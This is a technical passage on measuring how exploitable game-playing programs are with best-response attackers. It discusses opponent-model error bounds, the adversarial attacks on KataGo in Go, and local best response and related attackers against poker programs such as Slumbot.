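The error counts twice because the copy may make the best response's winnings look too low and the chosen attacker's look too high. For the rock-paper-scissors copy, with $T=1$, $R=2$ and $\delta=0$, the bound is 0.8 and the actual gap is 0.25.

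The next table gives the bound as a multiple of $R$ for an attacker that plays perfectly against the copy.

| Error per decision ($\varepsilon$) | 1 decision | 10 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

No gap can exceed $R$, so any entry above 1 is useless. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a copy that is within 1% of the target at every decision in a game of 100 decisions. Reducing the bound to 5% of $R$ in such a game would require an error of about 0.025% per decision.

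The bound is often pessimistic, but small errors can add up to a large gap. Suppose the attacker first chooses between two lines of play, A and B, and then wins if the target blunders on any of its next 100 moves. In line A, the target blunders with probability 0.01 on each move and the copy never blunders. In line B, these probabilities are reversed. A perfect search against the copy chooses line B, with a predicted win rate of 63%. The attacker then loses every game against the real target, although line A would have won 63% of them.

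Published results have a similar form. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) proves bounds for programs that learn models of both the opponent and the game. It too measures the opponent model's error by the largest total variation distance over all states. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the value of one policy in two models and obtains an error term proportional to the number of steps. The formula above behaves the same way while $T\varepsilon$ is small, since $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$ is then close to $T\varepsilon$.

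### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

The bound depends on the copy's largest error, but training usually minimises its average error over recorded positions. Suppose a copy matches the target exactly except in one kind of position, where the target always blunders and the copy never does. If one in 10,000 recorded positions is of this kind, the copy's average error is 0.0001, and it would score extremely well on any ordinary accuracy test. But if an attacker could steer every game to such a position, the copy would fail to predict the target's blunder in every game.

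The coverage problem is that the records cover positions that arise in ordinary play, while a best response may lead to other positions. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* includes a separate term for this problem in its performance guarantee. The term measures the error that arises when a model is accurate in the situations one policy visits but the optimal policy visits different ones. In a search for an attacker, the optimal policy is the best response, which the evaluator doesn't have. The problem can also affect a copy trained on the target's own moves. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the part of a network that predicts the opponent may be usable only on positions like those it was trained on.

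An obvious remedy is to keep retraining the copy on the attacker's latest games. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train an attacker and an imitator of its victim at the same time. In four simulated physical contests, including sumo wrestling, their attackers won or tied more often than attackers trained with earlier methods.

Retraining corrects the copy much more reliably when it predicts a weakness the target doesn't have than when it misses a real one. In the example with two lines of play, the copy wrongly predicts blunders on line B, so the attacker plays that line, the target never blunders, and the copy soon learns this. On line A, the copy predicts no blunders even though the target can make them. The attacker therefore has no reason to play line A, and no game ever supplies the data that would correct the copy.

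Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found this problem in an enlarged version of Leduc poker. Their program starts from near-perfect play and departs from it only when the observed hands give strong evidence that the opponent deviates. They tested it on three opponents that played perfectly except for blunders when they held a pair and faced a bet. An exact best response would have won 1.30 to 1.39 chips per hand from them. After 800 hands, the program had won nothing from any of the three, because the relevant situations had come up too rarely to confirm the blunders.

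Li and Huang had chosen these three from twelve candidates because their blunders seldom appeared in the data. They rejected eight of the others because ordinary play reached the blunders too often, and the ninth because its blunder was worth too little. The experiment therefore shows how completely a program can miss a large weakness, but not how often this happens.

More data helps, though slowly. Li and Huang also tested twelve opponents in the same game whose errors were small and spread over many decisions. An exact best response profited from all twelve, by an average of 0.38 chips per hand. The program confirmed a deviation in none of them after 800 hands, in one after 2,400 and in four after 5,000.

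Another remedy is to make unusual moves on purpose and record the replies. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) had their poker program play a random legal action 15% of the time while it learned to predict opponents. This works for weaknesses that take one or two unusual moves to reach. But in a game with three legal actions per turn, the program randomly picks any particular action only 5% of the time. If a trap requires five particular moves that the program would never otherwise make, random play produces the sequence about three times in ten million attempts.

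### Hedging against the copy's errors

An attacker that relies completely on a poor copy of the policy can do worse than one that ignores the copy. Li and Huang tested an attacker that responded immediately to an incomplete model of its opponent in the standard six-card version of Leduc poker. Against one opponent, it scored 0.66 chips per hand less than perfect play guarantees. A best response could gain at least 0.20 chips per hand against every opponent in that group, but an evaluator who relied on this attacker would have found no weakness.

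Planning against a learned copy is riskiest when the target policy is strong. Against a nearly perfect policy, many actions have almost the same value, so small errors in the copy determine which one looks best. Li and Huang note that a best response to a nearly perfect model tends to resolve these near-ties in an extreme way, for instance by always choosing one of two actions that perfect play would mix.

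*StratFormer* shows the same pattern. The program won 0.84 big blinds per hand from the most exploitable of its twelve test opponents, whose exploitability was 1.26. Against an opponent with an exploitability of 0.23, it lost 0.17 per hand, clearly worse than the equilibrium policy did on the same deals. Not all of this shortfall comes from the opponent model, because the program also had to recognise each opponent during play, and its training deliberately kept it closer to equilibrium against less exploitable opponents.

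A standard hedge is the restricted response, in which the attacker prepares for an opponent that follows the copy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can. At $p=1$ this is a best response to the copy, and at $p=0$ it is perfect play. Designers of poker programs mostly use such hedges to stop opponents from exploiting the attacker in return. An evaluator doesn't need that protection because the target policy is fixed, but the hedge also limits the loss when the copy is wrong.

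The hedge weakens the attack even when the copy is right. Li and Huang gave their method an exact model of one highly exploitable opponent and set $p$ to 0.5. The hedged attacker won only 46% of what a best response would have won, so an evaluator would have reported less than half of the weakness.

Hernandez and colleagues take a milder precaution against errors in the opponent model. They use the model only as a prior over the opponent's moves, which the search can revise, because they expect an attacker that fully trusts an imperfect model to be brittle. But with more simulations, the search relies less on the prior and more on its own estimate of the opponent's best reply. In the limit, the attacker plans against a perfect opponent, so it has no reason to set a trap that only this target would fall into.

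## How much did a wrong opponent model hide in the Go experiments?

Both players in Go see the whole board, so an attacker's opponent model can be wrong about the target's replies but not about hidden information. The attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, therefore isolate one kind of error fairly well. Wang and colleagues had a trained attacker play the same KataGo network several times and changed only how the attacker predicted KataGo's moves. In one test, the attacker lost most of its games with the less accurate model and won most of them with the more accurate one. In other tests, the more accurate model made no measurable difference.

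KataGo combines a policy network and a value network with tree search. Without search, the attacked network plays at the level of a top-100 European player. The researchers estimate that it is superhuman with 128 visits per move. The attacker could run the network on any position but could not use its weights.

They trained two relevant attackers. The pass attacker learned only from games against KataGo without search. It claims a small corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo evaluates its position as far ahead and passes before capturing those stones, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the usual rules for computer Go, KataGo gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, so it loses. After patching KataGo against early passing, the researchers trained the cyclic attacker against longer and longer searches. According to the project's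 website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this attacker gets KataGo to build a large circular group of stones and then let it die.

### Four models of KataGo

The attackers use a variant of Monte Carlo tree search called adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. The paper describes four ways for this search to predict KataGo's replies.

A-MCTS-S draws the opponent's reply from KataGo's policy network. This is an exact model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. A-MCTS-S++ removes a small mismatch by also averaging the network's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does by default, but it still doesn't model the search.

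A-MCTS-R, the recursive version, runs KataGo's own search at every KataGo turn in the attacker's tree. The fourth proposal, A-MCTS-VM, fine-tunes a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves KataGo makes against the attacker when it searches. Wang and colleagues did not test it, because fine-tuning requires the network's weights. The fine-tuned network would be a learned copy of the opponent, so it would carry the risks described in the previous section.

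The table gives the approximate cost of one move for an attacker with a search budget of 600 visits, where $V$ is KataGo's budget.

| Opponent model | Network evaluations per move | Exact when |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | 600 | KataGo plays without search or averaging |
| A-MCTS-S++ | up to 4,800 | KataGo plays without search |
| A-MCTS-R | up to $600\,V$ | always, if it simulates all $V$ visits |
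| A-MCTS-VM | 600, plus the cost of training the copy | the copy's predictions are perfect |

The recursive figure is an upper limit, since many of the attacker's visits fall on its own turns. For a 200-visit attacker facing a 64-visit KataGo, Wang and colleagues counted 6,500 evaluations per move, about half of $200\times64$. Against a KataGo that uses a million visits, half of the limit is still 300 million evaluations per move. They therefore included the recursive version mainly to find out how much an attacker could gain from a correct model of its opponent.

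### What eight visits of search concealed

The pass attacker, searching with 200 visits, won all 160 test games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used just 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15.3% with A-MCTS-S but was 87.8% with A-MCTS-R.

We can relate these win rates to exploitability by counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and having the players swap colours. A win rate $w$ then gives a score of $2w-1$, which is −0.69 for the simpler model and 0.76 for the recursive one. Exploitability can't be negative, so the first score reveals no weakness. The second shows that, apart from sampling error, the program's exploitability is at least 0.76 out of a possible 1.

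The attacker's networks, its number of visits and the target were the same in both tests. The recursive version uses much more computing time, so the researchers also tested whether extra computation alone would help. They gave A-MCTS-S more visits against the 8-visit KataGo, and its win rate did not rise. A longer search against the wrong opponent mostly refines a plan for beating that opponent. Here the plan relied on KataGo passing too early. An early pass loses as soon as the attacker passes in reply, and a search of a few visits is probably enough to reveal that.

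The size of the effect depends on how the programs are set up. The first version of the paper, from 2022, tested the pass attacker under different settings, and it did much better against short searches. Against KataGo at 32 visits, it won 80% of games with the simpler opponent model and over 99% with the recursive one. Against 64 visits, an attacker with the simpler model and 4,096 visits of its own won up to 54%, about the same as the 49% won by a recursive attacker with 200 visits, and it used somewhat less compute per move. Extra search made up for the wrong model in that case. The researchers later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches and got the figures above. The 72-point difference at 8 visits therefore describes one attacker in one configuration, and it would be a mistake to use it to correct other results.

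Even with a correct model of KataGo, the recursive attacker won only 8% of its games when KataGo searched with 16 visits. Perhaps a 16-visit search is usually enough for KataGo to avoid the passing trick. Another possible reason is that the attacker had trained only against KataGo without search, and a correct model inside the tree does not retrain the attacker's value network. Either way, 8% is a poor measure of how exploitable KataGo was. The cyclic attacker later won 973 of 1,000 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, so a much better attack on the 16-visit version almost certainly existed.

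### Won positions that the attacker gave away

An expert Go player on the team reviewed ten games that the cyclic attacker had lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In four of them, the attacker could have captured the circular group immediately or on its next turn, but let it escape. In some of these cases, the attacker delayed the capture because its opponent model wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend the group. A-MCTS-R chose the right move in such positions.

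In the other six games, the attacker never had a clear chance to capture, because KataGo broke out of the encirclement or connected the group to another. A better opponent model might have helped earlier in those games, but the analysis gives no evidence that it would have.

Wang and colleagues then measured how much of KataGo's search the attacker has to simulate. They took 50 games in which the cyclic attacker, using A-MCTS-S++ and 600 visits, played against a KataGo with a million visits per move. The attacker lost nine. In five of those losses, the expert found that the attacker had at some point held a position it could have won against any defence. The researchers reran the attacker's search from the last such position in each of these five games, using different numbers of simulated KataGo visits.

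| Simulated KataGo visits | Positions with a correct move, out of 5 | Simulated visits per attacker move, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 | 600 |
| 10 | 2 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 6 million |
| 100,000 | 5 | 60 million |

No position went back to a wrong move as the simulated search grew. The smaller simulations in the table are the useful ones for an evaluator. Simulating 100 visits is a very rough imitation of a million-visit search, yet it corrected three of the five blunders with at most 60,000 extra visits per move, 6% of the number KataGo itself used. Correcting all five took up to 60 times as many visits as KataGo used. The paper recommends partial simulation for future attacks on programs that search heavily.

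If every corrected move had led to a win, the attacker's record would have improved from 41 wins in 50 games to 44 with 100 simulated visits, and to 46 with 100,000. These figures are optimistic because the attacker would still have had to play the rest of each game correctly, and because the study covered only games lost with the non-recursive model. Nobody checked whether the recursive version would have lost any of the 41 games that the non-recursive one won.

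A study of whole games avoids that selection. The researchers used a weaker attacker, an earlier version of the cyclic one with 128 visits, so that its win rate would have room to rise. They matched it against an 8,192-visit KataGo and varied the number of simulated visits, with 48 games for each setting. The win rate tended to go up with more simulation, though not at every step. With 48 games on each side and win rates near 50%, the 95% margin on a difference between two settings is about

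$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.25}{48}}\approx0.20,$$

or 20 percentage points. The overall trend is some evidence of a benefit, but the experiment cannot say how large it is, or whether 100 simulated visits are better than 10. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 770 games per setting. Wang and colleagues planned a larger experiment against a million-visit KataGo.

### Where the cheap model was good enough

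For the fully trained cyclic attacker, A-MCTS-S did as well as A-MCTS-R against KataGo at up to 128 visits, the range in which compute limits allowed the two opponent models to be compared. A-MCTS-S, which needs less compute, kept winning at higher visit counts. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits (95% interval about 69% to 91%) and 72% of 50 games at ten million (about 58% to 84%). The intervals overlap enough that even the decline between the two is uncertain.

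As the rock-paper-scissors example showed, a model of the opponent only has to be accurate enough for the attacker to rank its own options correctly. A model without search can meet that standard even though it is a poor guide to how a ten-million-visit KataGo plays in general. KataGo's network badly misjudges circular groups, and search often fails to correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that a million-visit KataGo had lost, each the last in which it could still have won, and gave the program a billion visits to find a correct move. It chose a losing move in all five. In positions like these, the network alone and the full program make the same kind of error, so a model of the network predicts the program well where the attacker most needs an accurate prediction.

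Training probably increased this agreement. The expert compared 25 wins by an early cyclic attacker against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the final attacker against KataGo at ten million visits, and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average rose from 6.4 to 8.4, a statistically significant difference. The distance was only three moves in six of the early wins, but at least five in all of the later ones. The final attacker had learned to set traps too deep for KataGo's search to detect, and leaving the search out of the prediction does the least harm when the search would miss the trap anyway.

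The two attackers also trained differently. The pass attacker trained only against KataGo without search, whereas the cyclic attacker's training opponents searched, eventually with about 131,000 visits. As the previous section explained, training games against the real program can partly make up for a wrong model in the tree. The experiments don't separate this advantage from that of finding a deeper weakness, but they suggest that a wrong model weakens an attack most when the attacker has a shallow exploit and hasn't trained against the program it is attacking.

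The evidence that the low-compute model suffices stops at 128 visits, however, because there was no full recursive attacker to compare it with above that. The five blunders against the million-visit KataGo show that the wrong model was still hurting the attack there. At a win rate of 82%, a better model could add at most 18 percentage points, while the pass attacker's win rate of 15.3% left room for a large hidden error.

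### Is a searching program more robust, or only harder to model?

Attackers in these experiments generally win less often as KataGo searches more. But each increase in KataGo's search also makes A-MCTS-S a worse model of it, which lowers the attacker's win rate whether or not KataGo has become harder to beat. The drop in win rate can therefore overstate how much search improves KataGo's robustness.

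Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can produce the whole effect. Suppose a program plays the rock-heavy target strategy without search (rock 0.5, paper 0.25, scissors 0.25) and a paper-heavy one with search (rock 0.25, paper 0.5, scissors 0.25). Both have an exploitability of 0.25, but the best response is paper to the first and scissors to the second. An attacker that always models the version without search plays paper against both, so it wins 0.25 per game against the first and breaks even against the second. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that search had removed the weakness.

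When KataGo went from no search to 8 visits, the pass attacker's win rate fell by 84.7 points with the simpler opponent model and by 12.2 points with the recursive one. As a rough estimate, then, six sevenths of the robustness that 8 visits appeared to provide came from the attacker's wrong model. An early version of the cyclic attacker, which had trained against at most 256 visits, shows the same effect less precisely. It did worse with A-MCTS-S++ as KataGo searched more, but won all of its games with A-MCTS-R.

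Wang and colleagues acknowledge this confound and two others. One is that the attacker's networks were trained against opponents that searched much less, which a better opponent model doesn't fix. The other is that more search might make KataGo less likely to build circular groups without making it any better at judging them. Only this last one isn't really an error in measuring exploitability, because a program that no attacker can lead into such a position is safe from this particular attack, however badly it would play there.

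To avoid the first two confounds, the researchers tested KataGo without an attacker. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, chose the last position in each from which it could still have won, and had it search those positions for longer. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. This improvement comes from KataGo itself, since the test involved no opponent model.

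The choice of positions somewhat favors the longer searches. All ten were included because KataGo had played a losing move in them at 1,600 visits, so a fresh search could do better by luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain why the number kept growing up to 500,000 visits. But these positions came from an attacker whose training opponents had used at most 256 visits, and even a billion visits did not help against the final attacker's deeper traps. More search helps KataGo avoid traps that an attacker has already learned to set, but these results don't measure how much it lowers KataGo's exploitability, because a best response would choose its traps to beat the longer search.

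The same caution applies to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), in which Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers that beat versions of KataGo hardened against the cyclic attack. These attackers also model the target using its network without its full search, and they also win less often as the target's search budget grows. One of the paper's three definitions of robustness is how efficiently a program can overcome its weaknesses by using more computation during play. The falling win rates are weaker evidence of this than they look, because the opponent model also becomes less accurate as the search budget grows.

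An inexact opponent model can still be far better than none. One attacker trained by Tseng and colleagues won 81% of its games against a hardened KataGo that used 512 visits per move. When the attacker played without its own search, and so without predicting replies, it won 13%.

### Modelling the wrong program

Wang and colleagues also tried the cyclic attacker, without retraining, on two other superhuman Go programs, Leela Zero (up to 40,000 visits per move) and ELF OpenGo (80,000 simulations). The attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so it was modeling the wrong opponent. The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

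The paper treats these wins as a notable success, since even the best human players almost never beat such programs. But the wins are nearly worthless as estimates of exploitability. Each program won well over 90% of the games, which on its own would suggest that the cyclic weakness was mostly specific to KataGo.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic strategy from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to beat Leela Zero, a program against which the automated attacker nearly always failed. Leela Zero was playing at 100,000 visits, more than twice the search budget in the automated test. The same player won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS Go server. The paper does not give a win rate for the human games against Leela Zero, so they don't provide a better estimate of its exploitability. A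 person can adjust to what the opponent actually does, whereas the automated attacker still used a model of KataGo and networks trained on KataGo's mistakes. The experiment doesn't show which of these two contributed more to the attacker's failures.

The cyclic attacker's games against people are an even clearer case. It lost to a Go novice on the team, and in a month on the KGS server it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. In all of these games it modeled its human opponents as KataGo without search. The researchers suspect that an accurate model would not have helped much, because their attackers transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo, and they may well be right about this attacker. But any strong Go program beats a novice almost every time, so the novice's exploitability is close to the maximum. The attacker revealed none of it, even though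 it had beaten a superhuman program.

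## How does a shallow or restricted search miss weaknesses that exist?

An attacker can predict the target perfectly and still miss most of its weaknesses. Local best response (LBR), for example, queries the target policy directly, so a wrong opponent model explains almost none of what it misses. Its results depend on how far ahead it searches, how it values positions beyond that point, and which bets it may make. When Lisý and Bowling changed only those settings, LBR's winnings against one poker program ranged from 496 to 4020 mbb/h.

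### How LBR chooses an action

Texas hold'em has four betting rounds. Each player gets two private cards before the first round. The dealer turns up three shared cards before the second round and one more before each of the last two.

LBR tracks the target's range, which is the probability of each pair of private cards the target might hold. At the start of a hand, all pairs that don't include LBR's own cards are equally likely. Each time the target acts, LBR updates the range by Bayes' rule, using the probability that the target's real policy would take that action with each pair.

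At its own turn, LBR goes through every possible set of remaining shared cards and computes its average chance $w$ of winning a showdown against the range. Let $P$ be the number of chips in the pot and $c$ the number LBR must add to call. If folding counts as 0, calling is worth

$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c.$$

To value a bet of $b$ chips on top of the call, LBR first computes the probability $f$ that the target folds immediately. It then removes the folding hands from the range and recomputes its chance of winning, $w_b$. The bet is worth

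$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\big[w_b(P+b)-(1-w_b)(c+b)\big].$$

LBR takes the action with the highest value and folds if no value is positive.

For example, suppose the pot is 2, there is nothing to call, and LBR wins 60% of showdowns. Checking is worth $0.6\times2=1.2$. If the target would fold 40% of its hands to a bet of 2, choosing them at random, LBR still wins 60% of the time when the target calls, and the bet is worth

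$$0.4\times2+0.6\,(0.6\times4-0.4\times2)=1.76.$$

LBR therefore bets. If the target folds mostly weak hands instead, LBR's chance of winning against the remaining hands might drop to 40%. The bet is then worth only 1.04, so LBR checks.

The formula looks ahead only as far as the target's next decision to fold or stay in. It treats a raise by the target like a call and assumes nobody bets again in the hand.

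### Betting before the cards are out

Because of that last assumption, LBR's estimate of the value of checking leaves out what it could gain by betting later, when more information is available about who is ahead.

The earlier test against a player who always calls shows what this costs. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response goes all-in after the last card on the better half of its hands, and wins three quarters of those bets:

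$$\tfrac12\times\big(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\big)\times200=50\text{ big blinds per hand}.$$

LBR won 34 without waiting and 49 when it waited until the third round. Lisý and Bowling calculated that it would win the full 50 if it waited until the last round.

An example helps explain the missing 16 big blinds. Suppose LBR has a 55% chance of winning, and the next card will change this to 90% or 20% with equal probability. Going all-in now earns $200\times(0.55-0.45)=20$ big blinds on average. Going all-in only after a good card earns $\tfrac12\times200\times(0.9-0.1)=80$. LBR goes all-in now because it compares the 20 with its share of a small pot rather than with the 80.

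The evaluator decides whether LBR waits, and waiting can lower its winnings. Against a player who picks legal actions at random, waiting until the third round roughly doubled LBR's winnings, from 39 to 81 big blinds per hand, when it could make a pot-sized or all-in bet. When LBR could only fold or call, waiting reduced its winnings from 15.7 to 2.2 big blinds per hand, probably because it then had to call the random player's huge early bets with hands it should have folded.

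### A value estimate that fits some opponents

*Approximate Exploitability* compares local best response (LBR) with ISMCTS-BR, a learned attacker that uses information-set Monte Carlo tree search, in limit hold'em, where the exact NashConv of simple policies is known. The figures are NashConv in milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h), so exploitability is half of each figure.

| Target | LBR | ISMCTS-BR | Exact value |
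|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| Always calls | 2310 | 2270 | 2330 |
| Plays at random | 5690 | 7960 | 8800 |

Against the player who always calls, LBR's assumption about how the target will play the rest of the hand is correct. LBR also loses no value by betting greedily in this version of poker. Each round offers a bet of fixed size, and betting in one round doesn't use up the bet in the next, so LBR's best play is to bet whenever it is ahead. The remaining difference from the exact value is within sampling error.

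LBR found only 65% of the random player's weakness, while ISMCTS-BR found 90%. A player who acts at random often folds later in the hand, and LBR's estimate leaves those folds out. Suppose LBR must call 1 to win a pot of 3, with a 20% chance at showdown. By its formula the call is worth $0.2\times3-0.8\times1=-0.2$. If the target never folds in this round, raising looks even worse, so LBR folds. But if the target folds half its hands at random in the next round, LBR could call now and bet 1 then, for an average profit of

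$$0.5\times3+0.5\,(0.2\times4-0.8\times2)=1.1.$$

ISMCTS-BR can learn about such folds because its value network trains on results against the target. In no-limit hold'em, it did about as well as LBR against the player who always calls, winning 49.7 big blinds per hand to LBR's 49.0. Against a player who calls half the time and raises half the time, it won 47.9, nearly twice LBR's best result of 24.4. This comparison is approximate because ISMCTS-BR's opponent could only raise by the size of the pot or go all-in, while LBR's opponent made random raises.

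The learned attacker can also fall short of a best response. Against a limit player who always raises, it won 89% of what a best response would have won. In the no-limit version, it won 77% of the 50 big blinds that *Approximate Exploitability* uses as an upper limit. The true maximum may be lower, in which case the attacker came closer to it than 77% suggests.

### Four programs and several menus

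Lisý and Bowling attacked competition programs that were built by solving a smaller version of the game. This smaller version groups similar hands together, which is called card abstraction, and allows only a few bet sizes. In real play, the programs treat any other bet as one of those sizes.

LBR also had a limited set of actions. The smallest set contained only folding and calling, and the next added a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. The largest had 55 bet sizes, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, as well as folding, calling and going all-in. For results labelled "last two" rounds in the table, LBR had to check or call in the first two. All results are in mbb/h.

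| LBR's menu | Active rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 1006 | 608 | 496 | 390 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | Last two | 4040 | 3852 | 4020 | 2597 |
| The program's own bets | Last two | 4743 | 4789 | not tested | not tested |
| Largest menu | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2429 |
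| Largest menu | Last two | 5062 | 4675 | 3763 | 3302 |

The 95% margins of error are between 47 and 163 mbb/h, far smaller than most of the differences. An evaluator who had tried only folding and calling would have reported Slumbot as exploitable for 522 mbb/h, less than it would lose by folding every hand. With two bet sizes and a rule about waiting, the figure was nearly eight times as high.

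With all rounds active, LBR won less from both versions of Hyperborean when it had the largest menu of actions than when it could only fold or call, as *Approximate Exploitability* also notes. The best attacker with a large menu must be at least as good as the best attacker limited to part of it. But LBR picks the bet with the highest estimated value, and a larger menu gives it more ways to bet too much too soon, which either commits its chips before it knows enough or makes the target fold while the pot is still small. Widening the menu therefore reduces the error from restriction but can increase the error from search by more.

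Most of the losses for both versions of Hyperborean came from the program's own bets (see that row of the table), which it doesn't need to translate. Lisý and Bowling attribute those losses to card abstraction. Adding bets that Hyperborean had to translate gained another 319 mbb/h against the 2013 version and nothing against the 2014 version.

### The program that LBR lost to

Lisý and Bowling also attacked a program with the opposite design. It treated every hand separately, with no card abstraction, but it could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. It played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.

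| Attacker | Active rounds | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| LBR: fold, call | All | −424 |
| LBR: fold, call | Last two | −819 |
| LBR: fold, call, pot, all-in | Last two | −536 |
| Exact best response with those four actions | All | 90 |
| LBR: largest menu | All | 1607 |
| LBR: largest menu | Last two | 2403 |

LBR lost to this program whenever it used only bets that the program's strategy covered, but these negative scores are not evidence of robustness. One of them, −819, is worse than the score from folding every hand.

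The exact best response lets us separate two of the errors that cause the exploitability gap. Within the four-action menu, the best possible attacker won 90 mbb/h and LBR lost 536, so LBR's search and its waiting rule lowered its result by 626 mbb/h. Restricting the attacker to that menu lowered the measured exploitability by at least $2403-90=2313$ mbb/h. Even a perfect search within the menu would therefore have missed at least 96% of the weakness, despite returning a positive score.

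The largest menu exposed errors in how the program translated unfamiliar bets. Suppose the pot is 10, the attacker bets 20, and the program treats this as a pot-sized bet of 10. Calling a pot-sized bet is profitable with any hand that wins more than a third of the time, but calling the real bet requires a win rate of 40%, because the program risks 20 to win 30. The program will lose money by calling with any hand that wins between 33% and 40% of the time, and it will misjudge the size of the pot for the rest of the hand.

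The 2403 figure is for a version that always translated a given bet the same way. Lisý and Bowling also tested random translation, which sometimes rounds a bet up and sometimes down. LBR still won 1981, with a margin of 224.

### Looking further ahead

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) describes an attacker, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), that partly remedies LBR's losses. CDBR searches a chosen number of actions ahead while holding the target's policy fixed. At the end of the search, it values each position as if both players would play perfectly from then on.

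If those values are exact, CDBR is guaranteed at least the game value on average, so its estimate of exploitability can't be negative. LBR has no such guarantee. Milec and colleagues tested both attackers in Leduc poker against policies from counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that approaches perfect play by repeatedly adjusting its policy. After 34 iterations, LBR could no longer win more than the game value, and it did worse as the target kept improving.

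CDBR's estimate is wrong for a different reason. It assumes that the target will stop making mistakes just beyond the search, so it doesn't steer the game toward mistakes further away. Looking further ahead reduces this error. Against a random player in Leduc, CDBR obtained 74% of a best response's gain when it looked one action ahead, 96% with three and 97% with five. In six-card Goofspiel, it obtained 91% with one action and 100% with three, even though three actions are less than a third of the game. But a random player makes mistakes throughout the game, so even a short search usually finds some. It is much harder to find the mistakes of a strong policy that makes only a few, deep in the game.

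A deeper search can also do worse than a shallower one. Suppose one line of play leads to a mistake worth 1 after two moves, and another leads to a mistake worth 5 after four. An attacker that looks one move ahead sees neither, so it chooses a line at random and wins 3 on average, provided it recognises each mistake on reaching it. An attacker that looks two moves ahead sees the smaller mistake and takes it, winning only 1. Only an attacker that looks four moves ahead reliably wins 5. Milec and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in their experiments and give the same explanation, that the attacker exploits an early mistake and so never reaches a larger one.

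### Two different Slumbots

*Approximate Exploitability* reports that ISMCTS-BR won 1259 mbb/h from Slumbot using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, without being told to wait for later rounds. The paper compares this score with the 522 and 763 that LBR won when it was active in all rounds. It concludes that LBR's much higher scores of 3763 and 4020 depended on tuning by people who knew poker.

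The comparison is seriously flawed because the two attackers played different programs. ISMCTS-BR played a reproduction of Slumbot 2016. Eric Jackson, who wrote Slumbot, supplied the data files, but the researchers ran them with newer code and a new configuration that Jackson thought best matched the original.

Milec and colleagues later obtained a Slumbot strategy from Jackson, who confirmed that it was the one used to test ISMCTS-BR, not the one LBR had originally attacked. With the same four actions, LBR won 1388 mbb/h against this strategy, with a margin of 150. Making LBR wait through the first two rounds no longer helped. The drop from 4020 to about 1400 therefore came from the change of target and is not evidence on whether learned attackers are worse than LBR.

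On the same copy, the two attackers performed about equally well. ISMCTS-BR's 1259 lies within LBR's margin of error, and *Approximate Exploitability* gives no margin for ISMCTS-BR. Training ISMCTS-BR used roughly 128 specialised chips to generate games, while LBR is a short program that needs no training. ISMCTS-BR's large advantage over simple opponents did not carry over to this one.

CDBR won 1774 from the same copy, with a margin of 137, so the other two attackers missed something. Slumbot's true exploitability could be far higher still, because all three attackers used the same four actions and none of them tested how Slumbot handles unfamiliar bets.

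### Recent evaluations with a fixed menu

Researchers still use LBR with a small menu of actions. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a no-limit hold'em program that can bet any amount. In 900,000 hands against Slumbot, it won 13.5 mbb/h with a margin of error of 36.7, which is effectively a tie. They then attacked it with LBR, using the four-action menu and waiting through the first two rounds.

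The paper reports a final LBR value of −1622.7, with a margin of 158.9, but doesn't specify whether LBR or the program lost that amount. If LBR lost it, LBR did more than twice as badly as a player who folds every hand, and the test revealed no weakness. If the program lost it, its exploitability is at least about 1460 mbb/h (assuming the usual units). The second reading seems more likely, because the paper plots the LBR results as head-to-head performance alongside the Slumbot match, where a positive number means the program won.

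On either reading, the test doesn't cover what is new about the program, which is its training with many bet sizes. Kubíček and colleagues argue that this training avoids the blind spots of programs with a fixed menu of bets, but an attacker that makes only pot-sized and all-in bets can't test that claim. The program without card abstraction beat an LBR limited to these same bets, although it was exploitable for at least 2403. The waiting rule is also open to question, since it greatly increased LBR's winnings against the original Slumbot but did not help against the reproduction.

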